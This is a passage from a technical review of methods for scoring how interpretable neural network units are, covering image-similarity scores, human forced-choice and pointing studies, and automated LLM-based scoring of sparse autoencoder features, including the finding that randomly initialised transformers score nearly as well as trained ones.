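Suppose that only three images activate a unit, and the rest drop out because their activation is 0. Two show parrots and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The third shows a ruler and has a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot. If the activations are 1 and 0.8 for the parrots and 0.1 for the ruler, the three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08. The score is then (0.72 + 0.01 + 0.008) / 0.98, or about 0.75. If the second parrot and the ruler swap activations, the score drops to about 0.18.

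To test whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants the 16 top images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Over 1,000 pairs of units, the majority choice matched the score 56% of the time when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart, and more than 93% of the time when they were at least 0.8 apart. The score is therefore reliable for large differences between units but little better than chance for small ones.

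The team applied the score to CLIP, a model that links images and text. Ordinary neurons in all the layers they tested averaged 0.0135, with almost no variation, while entries of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers averaged between 0.03 and 0.23. Part of this difference probably comes from how often the units are active, so a low score may mean only that a neuron is active on most images. An ordinary neuron in these layers can take positive or negative values, so after rescaling, most images end up near the middle of the range. All pairs of images then have about the same weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of any two images in the dataset (0.37 in the example above). This would explain why the neurons' scores are nearly identical, and why they all rise to about 0.48 when the embeddings come from another CLIP model, since CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly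 similar vectors.

### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only the images that activate a neuron most, cropped to the part relevant to its activation. Its clarity measure is the plain average similarity between these crops.

Clarity alone cannot distinguish a neuron with one vague theme from a neuron with two sharp themes. Suppose one neuron's top images are two parrots and two rulers, with a similarity of 0.9 within each kind and 0.1 between kinds. Its clarity is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 6, or 0.37. A second neuron has four loosely related images, each with a similarity of 0.37 to every other, so its clarity is the same. To separate such cases, SemanticLens sorts the images into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and defines polysemanticity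 as 1 minus the similarity of the two sums. The first neuron scores 0.89 and the second 0.46.

A third measure, redundancy, is the average similarity between each neuron and the neuron most like it. Dreyer and colleagues found more than a hundred neurons related to dogs in one ResNet. Average clarity doesn't account for such overlap, so a network could score high by having many clear neurons for the same few concepts. Counting unique detectors avoids this problem, but only for concepts on the list.

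In user studies, these measures correlated with people's judgments at 0.74 or higher. For polysemanticity, participants looked at a neuron's top 20 crops and reported whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. Across its studies, the team kept 218 of 306 sets of answers and dropped the rest, mainly because participants did badly on questions with a known answer. This is reasonable for paid online work, but the correlations therefore reflect the judgments of fairly attentive people.

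Dreyer and colleagues then used the measures to compare training methods on a small part of ImageNet. Applying dropout to 40% of the units in the second-to-last layer made the neurons of VGG networks clearer and more redundant. In one example, a neuron in the ordinary network responded to both feathers and sunsets, while the most similar neuron in the dropout network responded only to flamingo feathers. The redundancy makes sense, because duplicate neurons help a network that randomly loses units. The VGG result fits the earlier finding that AlexNet had more object detectors with dropout, but ResNets hardly changed, so neither result holds for all networks.

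A sparsity penalty had more consistent effects. The team added a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the activations in the second-to-last layer. In almost all cases, this made neurons clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. But the measures do not always improve together. Training networks to tell many classes apart, instead of just animals from objects, tended to increase both clarity and polysemanticity.

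### Comparing images by their active features

SemanticLens and the MonoSemanticity score both depend on an embedding model, which can favour some networks over others. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) replace this model with the network's own features in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network and describe each image by the set of autoencoder entries it activates above their usual level. The similarity of two images is the number of entries they share divided by the number that either activates. If one image activates feathers, beak and wing, and another activates feathers, beak and branch, they share two entries out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. The Tversky Monosemanticity Score of an entry is the average similarity between images that activate it.

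The idea is that a "bird wings" entry will usually be active together with entries for beaks and feathers, while an entry that mixes unrelated concepts will be active with a more varied set of entries. This works less well for a concept that occurs in many contexts. An entry that responded only to the colour red would be perfectly monosemantic, but it would get a low score because it would fire on cars, tomatoes and sunsets.

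For networks based on DINOv3, which spreads its image vectors widely, the new score and the MonoSemanticity score ranked entries similarly, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński also deleted the entries most relevant to a class and measured how much less accurately a simple classifier recognised it. Autoencoders with higher average scores tended to lose more accuracy. The new score predicted this loss better than the MonoSemanticity score did for CLIP, but slightly worse for DINOv3.

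Scoring autoencoder entries also avoids the main problem with scoring single neurons. If a layer is rotated, the autoencoder's weights can rotate with it, so its entries respond to the same images as before. A researcher could therefore train an autoencoder on each of two networks, one with batch normalisation and one without, and compare them regardless of how their axes are oriented. But the result would depend on each autoencoder's settings and how well it had learned. Filus and Pokuciński tested two types of autoencoder on the same network, and in one of them, allowing only 10 active entries per image gave much higher scores than allowing 32 or 64.

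### An activation function that favours single neurons

Researchers can also try to make features line up with neurons during training. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) did this for language models by replacing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's value x by its softmax. The softmax is eˣ for that neuron divided by the sum of eˣ over all neurons in the layer, so the softmax values in a layer sum to 1. In a layer of four neurons, SoLU leaves the values (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. It therefore mostly suppresses a feature spread over many neurons but lets through a feature that has its own neuron.

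On its own, SoLU made models predict text only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their spread, fixed this. SoLU models from 1 to 64 layers then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The data and other settings were also the same, so the comparison was unusually well matched.

The team then rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were marked interpretable, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, which had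 50 billion parameters, 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary ones were. With only 60 neurons per model, chance could easily produce a 9-point gap, but not the larger gap across the four smaller sizes.

SoLU may not account for all of the improvement. The team also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but kept the ordinary activation function, and its score fell about halfway between those of the other two models. The three raters also applied different standards. One passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%, apparently because this rater was less willing to ignore weak activations.

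Weak activations turned out to be the main problem with the result. The raters looked at activations before LayerNorm, but the rest of the network receives them after LayerNorm, which cancels any overall shrinking. SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look negligible to a rater and still reach the next layer at full strength, as long as nothing stronger is active at the same time.

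The team found signs that the models used this route. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. A researcher sorted about a thousand of its activations by whether they fitted this description. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew what to expect, although the team had a similar impression from other neurons. The models also did worse when spread-out features were suppressed and caught up once LayerNorm could restore them, which again suggests that they used this route.

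Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, since it let them understand many neurons they could not understand before. But they later added a note that the share of neurons with clear top examples is "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments". A training method can make a neuron's strongest activations consistent without making its weaker ones consistent.

Network Dissection and SemanticLens have the same limitation, because Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations and SemanticLens uses only a few dozen top images. The MonoSemanticity score includes every image, so weak activations can dominate it. For example, twenty images at full activation form 190 pairs with a total weight of 190, while a thousand images at a tenth of full activation form 499,500 pairs with a total weight of 4,995. A text version of this score, applied after the LayerNorm,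 would be a reasonable way to check the SoLU result.

### A test where the right concepts are known

The true features of a language model are unknown, so its neurons can't be checked against them. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) instead uses artificial data whose true features are known. Each input consists of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. One number mainly indicates the cluster, and another determines the correct answer, but the positions of both differ between clusters. The team trained networks with one hidden layer, using four different activation functions, and did not provide cluster labels.

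They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely at the two numbers that matter for one cluster. They also measured how much of the neuron's mean squared activity over all inputs came from that cluster. A neuron that fired equally for every cluster would score 4%. The last column below is the product of the two shares, which estimates what fraction of active neurons are both specialised and get more than half of their activity from their own cluster.

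| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Of these, over half of activity from own cluster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% (about 400) |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% (about 150) |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% (about 170) |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% (about 100) |

A neuron can have the right weights and still fire for the wrong inputs. The number that determines the answer in one cluster also varies in the other 24, where it is irrelevant, so a neuron that depends on it will respond to those inputs too unless something suppresses its response. ReGLU multiplies two weighted sums and sets the product to zero whenever the first sum is negative, which may be why its neurons are so selective.

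The best activation function depends on the measure. GELU has the largest share of specialised neurons, ReGLU has the most selective ones, and ReLU has the smallest share of neurons that meet both conditions but by far the largest number of them. The comparison is not quite even, because ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons have two sets of weights and both had to point at the same cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues also found that networks using these two functions could learn the task from fewer examples, so the networks may differ in accuracy.

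## Testing whether people understand a model's features

Concept overlap and image similarity are indirect measures of whether a person can understand a unit, which is what researchers usually want to know. People can feel sure they understand a unit and be wrong, so asking them isn't enough. Researchers therefore set tasks that people should do well only if they understand the unit, such as predicting its response to a new image.

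### Choosing between two images

Most human studies of units in image networks build on a task that Borowski and colleagues introduced. Each trial is about one unit, usually a channel, and its activation for an image is the average over all positions. The screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly on one side and nine that activate it least on the other. Two new images, called query images, appear between them, one from each extreme. The participant picks the query image that seems to belong with the strongly activating ones, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then sees the right answer.

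Suppose the strongly activating images show zebras, striped shirts and a barcode, and the weakly activating ones show clear skies and lakes. If the query images are a tiger and a snowfield, a participant who has noticed the stripes will pick the tiger as the strongly activating one. The task takes no knowledge of neural networks. In a study by Borowski and colleagues, lay participants who were told that the pictures were a computer program's favourite and non-favourite images did about as well as people who knew such networks. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, with 50% expected from guessing, and a model's score is the average over its units.

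The reference images help. Participants were right about 50% of the time with no reference images, 73% with one strongly activating photograph, and 91% with nine photographs from each extreme.

Reference images can also be synthetic, made by a program that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. Synthetic images helped Borowski's participants less than photographs did, and they may misrepresent the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that networks process synthetic images along largely different paths from photographs. They also altered a network so that its synthetic images showed whatever they chose, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Scores based on photographs are therefore safer for comparing models.

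### Nine models with similar scores

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the forced choice to compare nine image models. The oldest and smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained only on about a million ImageNet photographs, while others were first trained on 400 million captioned images. One was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The team drew 84 units at random from each model, choosing the layer first so that wide layers would not dominate the sample. About 30 people judged each unit, and 76,000 answers remained after attention checks.

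With photographs as references, the models scored around 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did worse. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no visible relation to these scores. The team designed the study to detect differences of 10 points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

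Models trained differently can also have similar averages but differ at a given depth. The study included two architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, both with and without training on captioned images. With this training, units in later layers were much easier to understand than units in early layers. The ImageNet versions showed this pattern only weakly.

A score of 80% describes performance only at the far ends of each unit's activation range. The photographs came from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and the strongly activating references and query images together made up roughly the top 200. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models, keeping the reference images but making the query images less extreme. With the smallest change, the strongly activating query image came from the 99th percentile, so about 12,800 images activated the unit more. Accuracy dropped sharply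 with photographs as references, and almost to 50% with synthetic images. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that were easiest at the extremes did not reliably stay the easiest, so a ranking of models based on extreme images may not hold for ordinary ones.

The harder test would be unfair if units responded to one thing at their highest activations and to something else at lower ones. The team looked for this in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth hump. This is fairly weak evidence, because the contributions of many features in a polysemantic unit can blend into one hump even though different features dominate at different activation levels. It therefore isn't clear whether people misunderstood the units or whether the reference images showed too little of what the units do.

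### Replacing people with an image comparison

The nine-model study cost about $12,000, mostly in payments to participants. To score more models, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, an embedding model tuned to match people's judgments of how alike two images look. For each query image, they subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating references from its average similarity to the strongly activating ones. The more this difference for the correct query image exceeds the difference for the other one, the closer the probability of a right answer is to 1. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 trials.

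These scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. Noise in the human answers limits the correlation across units to about 0.82. From the units that nobody had yet judged in each of two networks, the team also used the scores to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest. New participants did much better on the easy ones.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Each model's average score ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest, and more accurate models tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). Much of the difference between models seemed to come from a subset of very unclear units. In a ResNet-50 they tracked during training, the score rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved.

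DreamSim only measures how alike images look, but it reproduces the human scores almost as well as the noise in those scores allows. People may therefore solve the forced choice largely by matching appearances, without working out what the unit responds to. The DreamSim calculation also uses similarity to the weakly activating images, and there is evidence that people use those images too.

### Right answers by elimination

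Three of Borowski's participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. Colin and colleagues give an example in which these images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can then rule out a query image of corn without being able to say what the unit responds to.

People probably used elimination to score above 50% in Colin and colleagues' control. The control replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which carried almost no information, but it kept the weakly activating references. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy were 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32. Borowski's participants had stayed close to 50% when they saw no reference images, which suggests that the weakly activating images make elimination possible.

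The table shows Colin and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the baseline. The last row shows a correction they do not report, which divides each resulting margin by the difference between 100% and the baseline.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline, without useful references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

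Subtraction reverses the original ranking, while division leaves the two models nearly tied. (The 27 points that Colin and colleagues give for ViT-B/32 presumably come from unrounded scores.)

Division makes sense if people always answer correctly on the share k of units they understand and score only the baseline b on the rest. The score is then k + (1 − k)b, and solving for k gives (score − b) / (1 − b). Under the same assumptions, subtraction gives k(1 − b), which is smaller for a model with a higher baseline even when k is the same. If people understood every unit, ResNet-50 would gain only 40 points and ViT-B/32 would gain 46.4.

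Division also depends on the assumption that the units people don't understand are as easy to guess as the average unit. If elimination works mainly on units that people understand anyway, both shares in the last row are too low, perhaps by different amounts. Measuring the baseline for each unit separately would help check this.

Depending on the correction, the same answers put ResNet-50 ahead, ViT-B/32 ahead, or neither. They don't support a ranking of these two models, especially since a 3-point gap between samples of 84 units could be due to chance. Colin and colleagues did not measure baselines for the other seven models, so their order is uncertain too. The automated ranking of 835 models has the same problem, because its formula gives credit for elimination.

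An untrained network provides a different kind of baseline. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) compared versions of a single 11-layer architecture. Participants saw 24 images from one end of a channel's range and chose which of two other groups of 24 matched them. They were right 68% of the time for a network with random weights, 87% for one trained on 10,000 images without labels, and 96% for one trained on a million images with labels. Training must explain these differences, although the network trained with labels also had a hundred times as many images as the one trained without them.

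The 68% for the untrained network may reflect some real understanding of its units. In the automated study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 also scored above chance, and its units seemed to depend heavily on colour. People can understand a unit that responds to blue pictures even if the network was never trained. A researcher who wants to credit a training method with clearer units therefore needs both uninformative references, to measure how well people do without understanding the unit, and an untrained network, to measure how understandable units are before training.

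### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to rule out. In both, the participant first studies a synthetic image of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature fires. A program called RISE makes each heatmap by covering random parts of the photograph many times and recording how the activation changes.

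In the pointing task, the participant sees a new photograph and clicks where they expect the feature to fire. The score depends on how the heatmap's value at that pixel compares with its values elsewhere. Let p be the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and m the share with values below the heatmap's average. Then

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

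A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, a click on an average one 0.5, and a click on the coldest 0. The formula adjusts for how widely a feature fires, so a click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the photograph scores 0.875 when 60% of pixels are below average and 0.75 when 80% are.

Random clicks do not always average 0.5, the chance level that Colin and colleagues use for every feature. For a random click, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the share of pixels that are below average. This equals 0.5 only when m is 0.5. If a feature is focal, meaning it fires in one small area, and 80% of pixels are below average, random clicks average 0.35. The chance level therefore still varies between features and is lower for focal ones.

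In the describing task, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. A CLIP model then measures the similarity between the description and small crops around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs, and the average is the plausibility score. Descriptions of other features score 0.19 on average. The agreement score measures the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. A vague feature should produce low agreement and low confidence, while a misleading one should produce high confidence and low plausibility.

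### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues gave these tasks to 377 people, who provided about 13,400 usable answers on six models. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. ViT-S is smaller than the other five models, which are all about the same size.

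The features were sparse autoencoder entries from the end of each model. To choose them, the team trained a simple classifier on top of each model and, for each of 559 ImageNet photographs, selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. The number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

| Model | Training | Pointing (of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
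|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beats all four foundation models on pointing, plausibility and agreement, but its pointing lead over the better two, DINOv3 and CLIP, depends on how the heatmaps are made. When the team rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. SigLIP and DINOv2 remained well behind ViT-B. The supervised models have a more consistent advantage on the describing task, where ViT-B and ViT-S both beat all four foundation models on both scores.

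DINOv2's confidence ratings do not match its other three scores. In the nine-model study, people's more confident answers were more often correct for almost every model, so confidence can help separate clear trials from unclear ones within a model. But it can still be misleading when used to compare models.

The three interpretability scores had no significant correlation with how well the models classified images, labelled the pixels of a scene or grouped the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of task performance, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. A trade-off is still possible, because all the correlations with classification and pixel labelling were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, and the automated study of 835 models also found that more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

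Locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image, did predict the scores. The correlation between a model's average locality and its score was 0.91 for pointing, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. This makes sense, because people can see what to look at when the hot spot is small, but have to guess what the highlighted regions have in common when the heatmap is diffuse. The chance level of the pointing score can't explain the link, since that level is lower for more local features.

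Part of the link may still come from the method. The same kind of heatmap is used to measure a feature's locality, help participants understand the feature and score their clicks. It also determines where the plausibility crops are cut, although using whole photographs barely changed the order of the models. Agreement, the only score calculated without heatmaps, had the weakest correlation. In the nine-model study, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link within models. They found no meaningful relation between a neuron's score and either the local contrast of its activation map or how rarely it was active. They scored neurons with a different task, so the two studies' results don't contradict each other, but their finding makes locality less certain as a general explanation.

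DINOv3 may be better evidence, since its training explicitly encourages local features and it scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 at pointing. But the two models also differ in other ways, so a more direct test would be to train the same model with and without the part of the objective that encourages local features.

### Whether the supervised lead comes from the test

The supervised models had an advantage because they had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Colin and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on ImageNet and kept the features that mattered most for predicting its classes. Such features are likely to be easy to name because they help to tell named classes apart. The foundation models learned from broader collections, and their clearest features may concern things that ImageNet seldom shows. The result is therefore about features that are useful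 for classifying ImageNet photographs. Choosing features with other images and another task would show whether the gap is more general.

People may also be able to point at the right place without understanding the feature. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested a related task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that activated a unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with reference images and 60% without any. Choosing the copy that showed more of the main object was right 63% of the time, so the object is a good guess for where a unit responds, even for someone who knows nothing about the unit.

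If a supervised model's features fire mainly on the object that gives a photograph its label, participants will score well by clicking on that object. Foundation models may have more features that respond to backgrounds or to the whole scene, in which case this strategy would work less well for them. Colin and colleagues do not report a pointing test with uninformative references, the control that exposed the problem with the forced choice. In that control, the baselines of two models differed by 6.4 points. The two tests use different scales, but a similar difference in the pointing test would cancel ViT-B's lead over CLIP and DINOv3. The describing task does not involve clicking, but participants might also score well on it by naming the main object.

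The comparison also covers only the last layer of each model, so it can't show whether supervised training makes the rest of a network clearer. In a supervised classifier, the features in that layer are one simple step away from the class names, which could make them unusually easy to describe. But the choice of layer doesn't obviously favour the supervised models. In the nine-model study, the units of the caption-trained models were clearest in the later layers, so the last layer should be a good place to look in CLIP too. Across the 835 models in the automated study, scores generally rose with depth but fell in the last tenth of the layers.

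The autoencoders might also have suited some models better than others. They reproduced about 72% of the variation in the activations of the two supervised models, 73% for CLIP, 80% to 82% for the DINO models and 90% for SigLIP. Poor reconstruction therefore can't explain SigLIP's low score. But the features that people judged left out more than a quarter of the variation in the supervised models' activations. If the missing part is harder to understand, the supervised models' scores are too high.

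Chance variation in the autoencoders is a smaller concern. The team trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start and found close matches for between 50% and 84% of the original features. Counting only the matched features changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models.

The gap may also appear only with autoencoder features. The nine-model study scored neurons and found little overall difference between caption-trained models and their ImageNet counterparts, which fits Colin and colleagues' view that scoring neurons can hide real differences. But the result could also fit with the supervised lead coming from the autoencoders or from how the team chose features. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues found that autoencoder features did not score systematically better than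 a layer's original units on their automated forced choice. Running the pointing and describing tasks on the neurons of the same six models, with features chosen the same way, would help to separate these explanations.

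## Scoring features with automated explanations

Human studies can cover only a small fraction of a model's units. The comparison of nine image models used 84 units from each, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a language model can have more than 100,000 entries. Language model researchers therefore usually have another language model describe each unit and then test the description.

### From activating examples to a score

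OpenAI introduced automated explanation scoring in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, and the research group EleutherAI later made it much cheaper. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two groups' systems dominate current practice. The paper describes three stages that they share: a language model writes a description of each unit, a language model makes predictions from the description, and researchers combine the units' scores into one.

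Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built the EleutherAI system, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a language model and recorded where each SAE entry was active. An explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) then wrote a short description of each entry from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were specific but missed the weaker ones, while those based on examples from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

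A scorer, also a language model, then tests the description on other passages. In simulation, the original test, the scorer predicts the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the unit. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 units with Llama costs about $600 to $700 with detection or fuzzing, and $3,600 to $18,700 with simulation.

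Detection and fuzzing scores are often given as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which uses the scorer's confidence in each answer. The curve plots the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts against the share of non-activating passages it accepts, as the confidence required for a "yes" falls. The area equals the probability that the scorer gives a random activating passage a higher confidence than a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scorer gets 1.

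Suppose a unit activates on the word "trial" in reports about courts but not in medical texts. The table shows invented values for a scorer's confidence that each passage activates the unit, given each of two descriptions of the unit.

| Passage | Active? | "The word 'trial' in court reports" | "Nouns in formal writing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial opened before a full courtroom | yes | 0.95 | 0.6 |
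| Her lawyer asked to delay the trial | yes | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Half the patients in the trial took a placebo | no | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| The recipe needs two ripe bananas | no | 0.05 | 0.4 |

There are four ways to pair an active passage with an inactive one. The first description ranks the active passage higher in all four pairs, so its AUROC is 1. The second does so in only two, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

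A third description, "the word 'trial'", would do worse on detection than on fuzzing, because in detection the scorer would wrongly accept the medical passage. In fuzzing, the marks in that passage would probably fall on other words, such as "patients", and the scorer would correctly reject them. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests. But if the inactive passages are a random sample of text, few of them will contain "trial", and this description will do well on both.

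Scoring still requires passages on which the unit is inactive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that checking a description only against a unit's top inputs measures recall, the share of those inputs that the description fits. The description "an animal" would receive a perfect recall score for a unit that fires only on dogs.

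To check the automated scores against human judgment, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text that activated each unit. The rank correlation between the scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This supports using the scores to sort good descriptions from bad ones, but it does not show that a model with a higher average score has learned features that are easier to understand.

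### Random transformers with high scores

Heap and colleagues tested this by scoring untrained networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each, which differed in their weights and in their embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens).

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original random start | Pythia's original random start |
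| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

In the noise control, the word "dog" has a different vector every time it appears, so no unit can respond to it consistently. The explanation scores should therefore be close to chance.

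The team trained separate SAEs on the residual stream of each version, at every layer in the smaller models and every second or fourth layer in the larger ones. Each SAE had 64 times as many entries as its layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The team sampled 100 entries from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and tested them, mainly by fuzzing.

For Pythia-6.9B, the ROC curves of the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In every version except the noise control, larger models had higher scores. The pattern also held with ten times as much SAE training data and with different SAE sizes. A sample of 100 entries is too small to rule out a slight advantage for the trained models, but a large one would have been visible.

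Random models do not always score as well as trained ones. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Earlier work at Anthropic found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In another study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the data. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, so a unit that merely detects the word seems meaningful. Useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare and do not correspond to a single input token.

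### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the trained and random networks to have different kinds of features, so they measured how many different tokens each SAE entry responds to. They took the passages that activate an entry most and added up its activation on each token. If pᵢ is the share of the total that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An entry that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

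In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties of the text. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. For example, one entry in the step-0 network fired on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. In the trained network, an entry in layer 8 fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. But the trained network also had simple entries, including one in its first layer that fired on "Security".

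The noise control had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning. The control's entries fired on many tokens with no pattern that the explainer could describe. The trained networks differed in having a group of entries with both high entropy and high explanation scores. In the random networks, entries that fired on more tokens generally had worse scores. A researcher who compares training methods should therefore plot the two measures against each other instead of reporting either average alone.

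Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction. A feature for the days of the week has higher entropy than one for "bank" in the financial sense, even though only the second depends on context.

### Why a random network has units that are easy to describe

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that the input is already in superposition and a random network preserves the superposition. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and only a few entries of z are nonzero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features are active, so an SAE may still find them. Transformer layers also have nonlinear steps, which this argument doesn't cover.

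The second hypothesis is that random networks make their input sparser, or even create sparse structure. To test this, the team passed artificial data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs. An SAE needed far less activity to represent superposed inputs than to represent Gaussian noise. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that they were fairly sparse regardless of the input. Passing standard word vectors through a random network also made them easier to represent sparsely.

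Both effects may contribute, and the team left open which matters more in transformers. The noise control shows that sparsity alone is not enough for a high explanation score. A unit is easy to describe only if its activity depends on something consistent in the text. In a random network, the most obvious candidate is the identity of the current token.

### When simple features win

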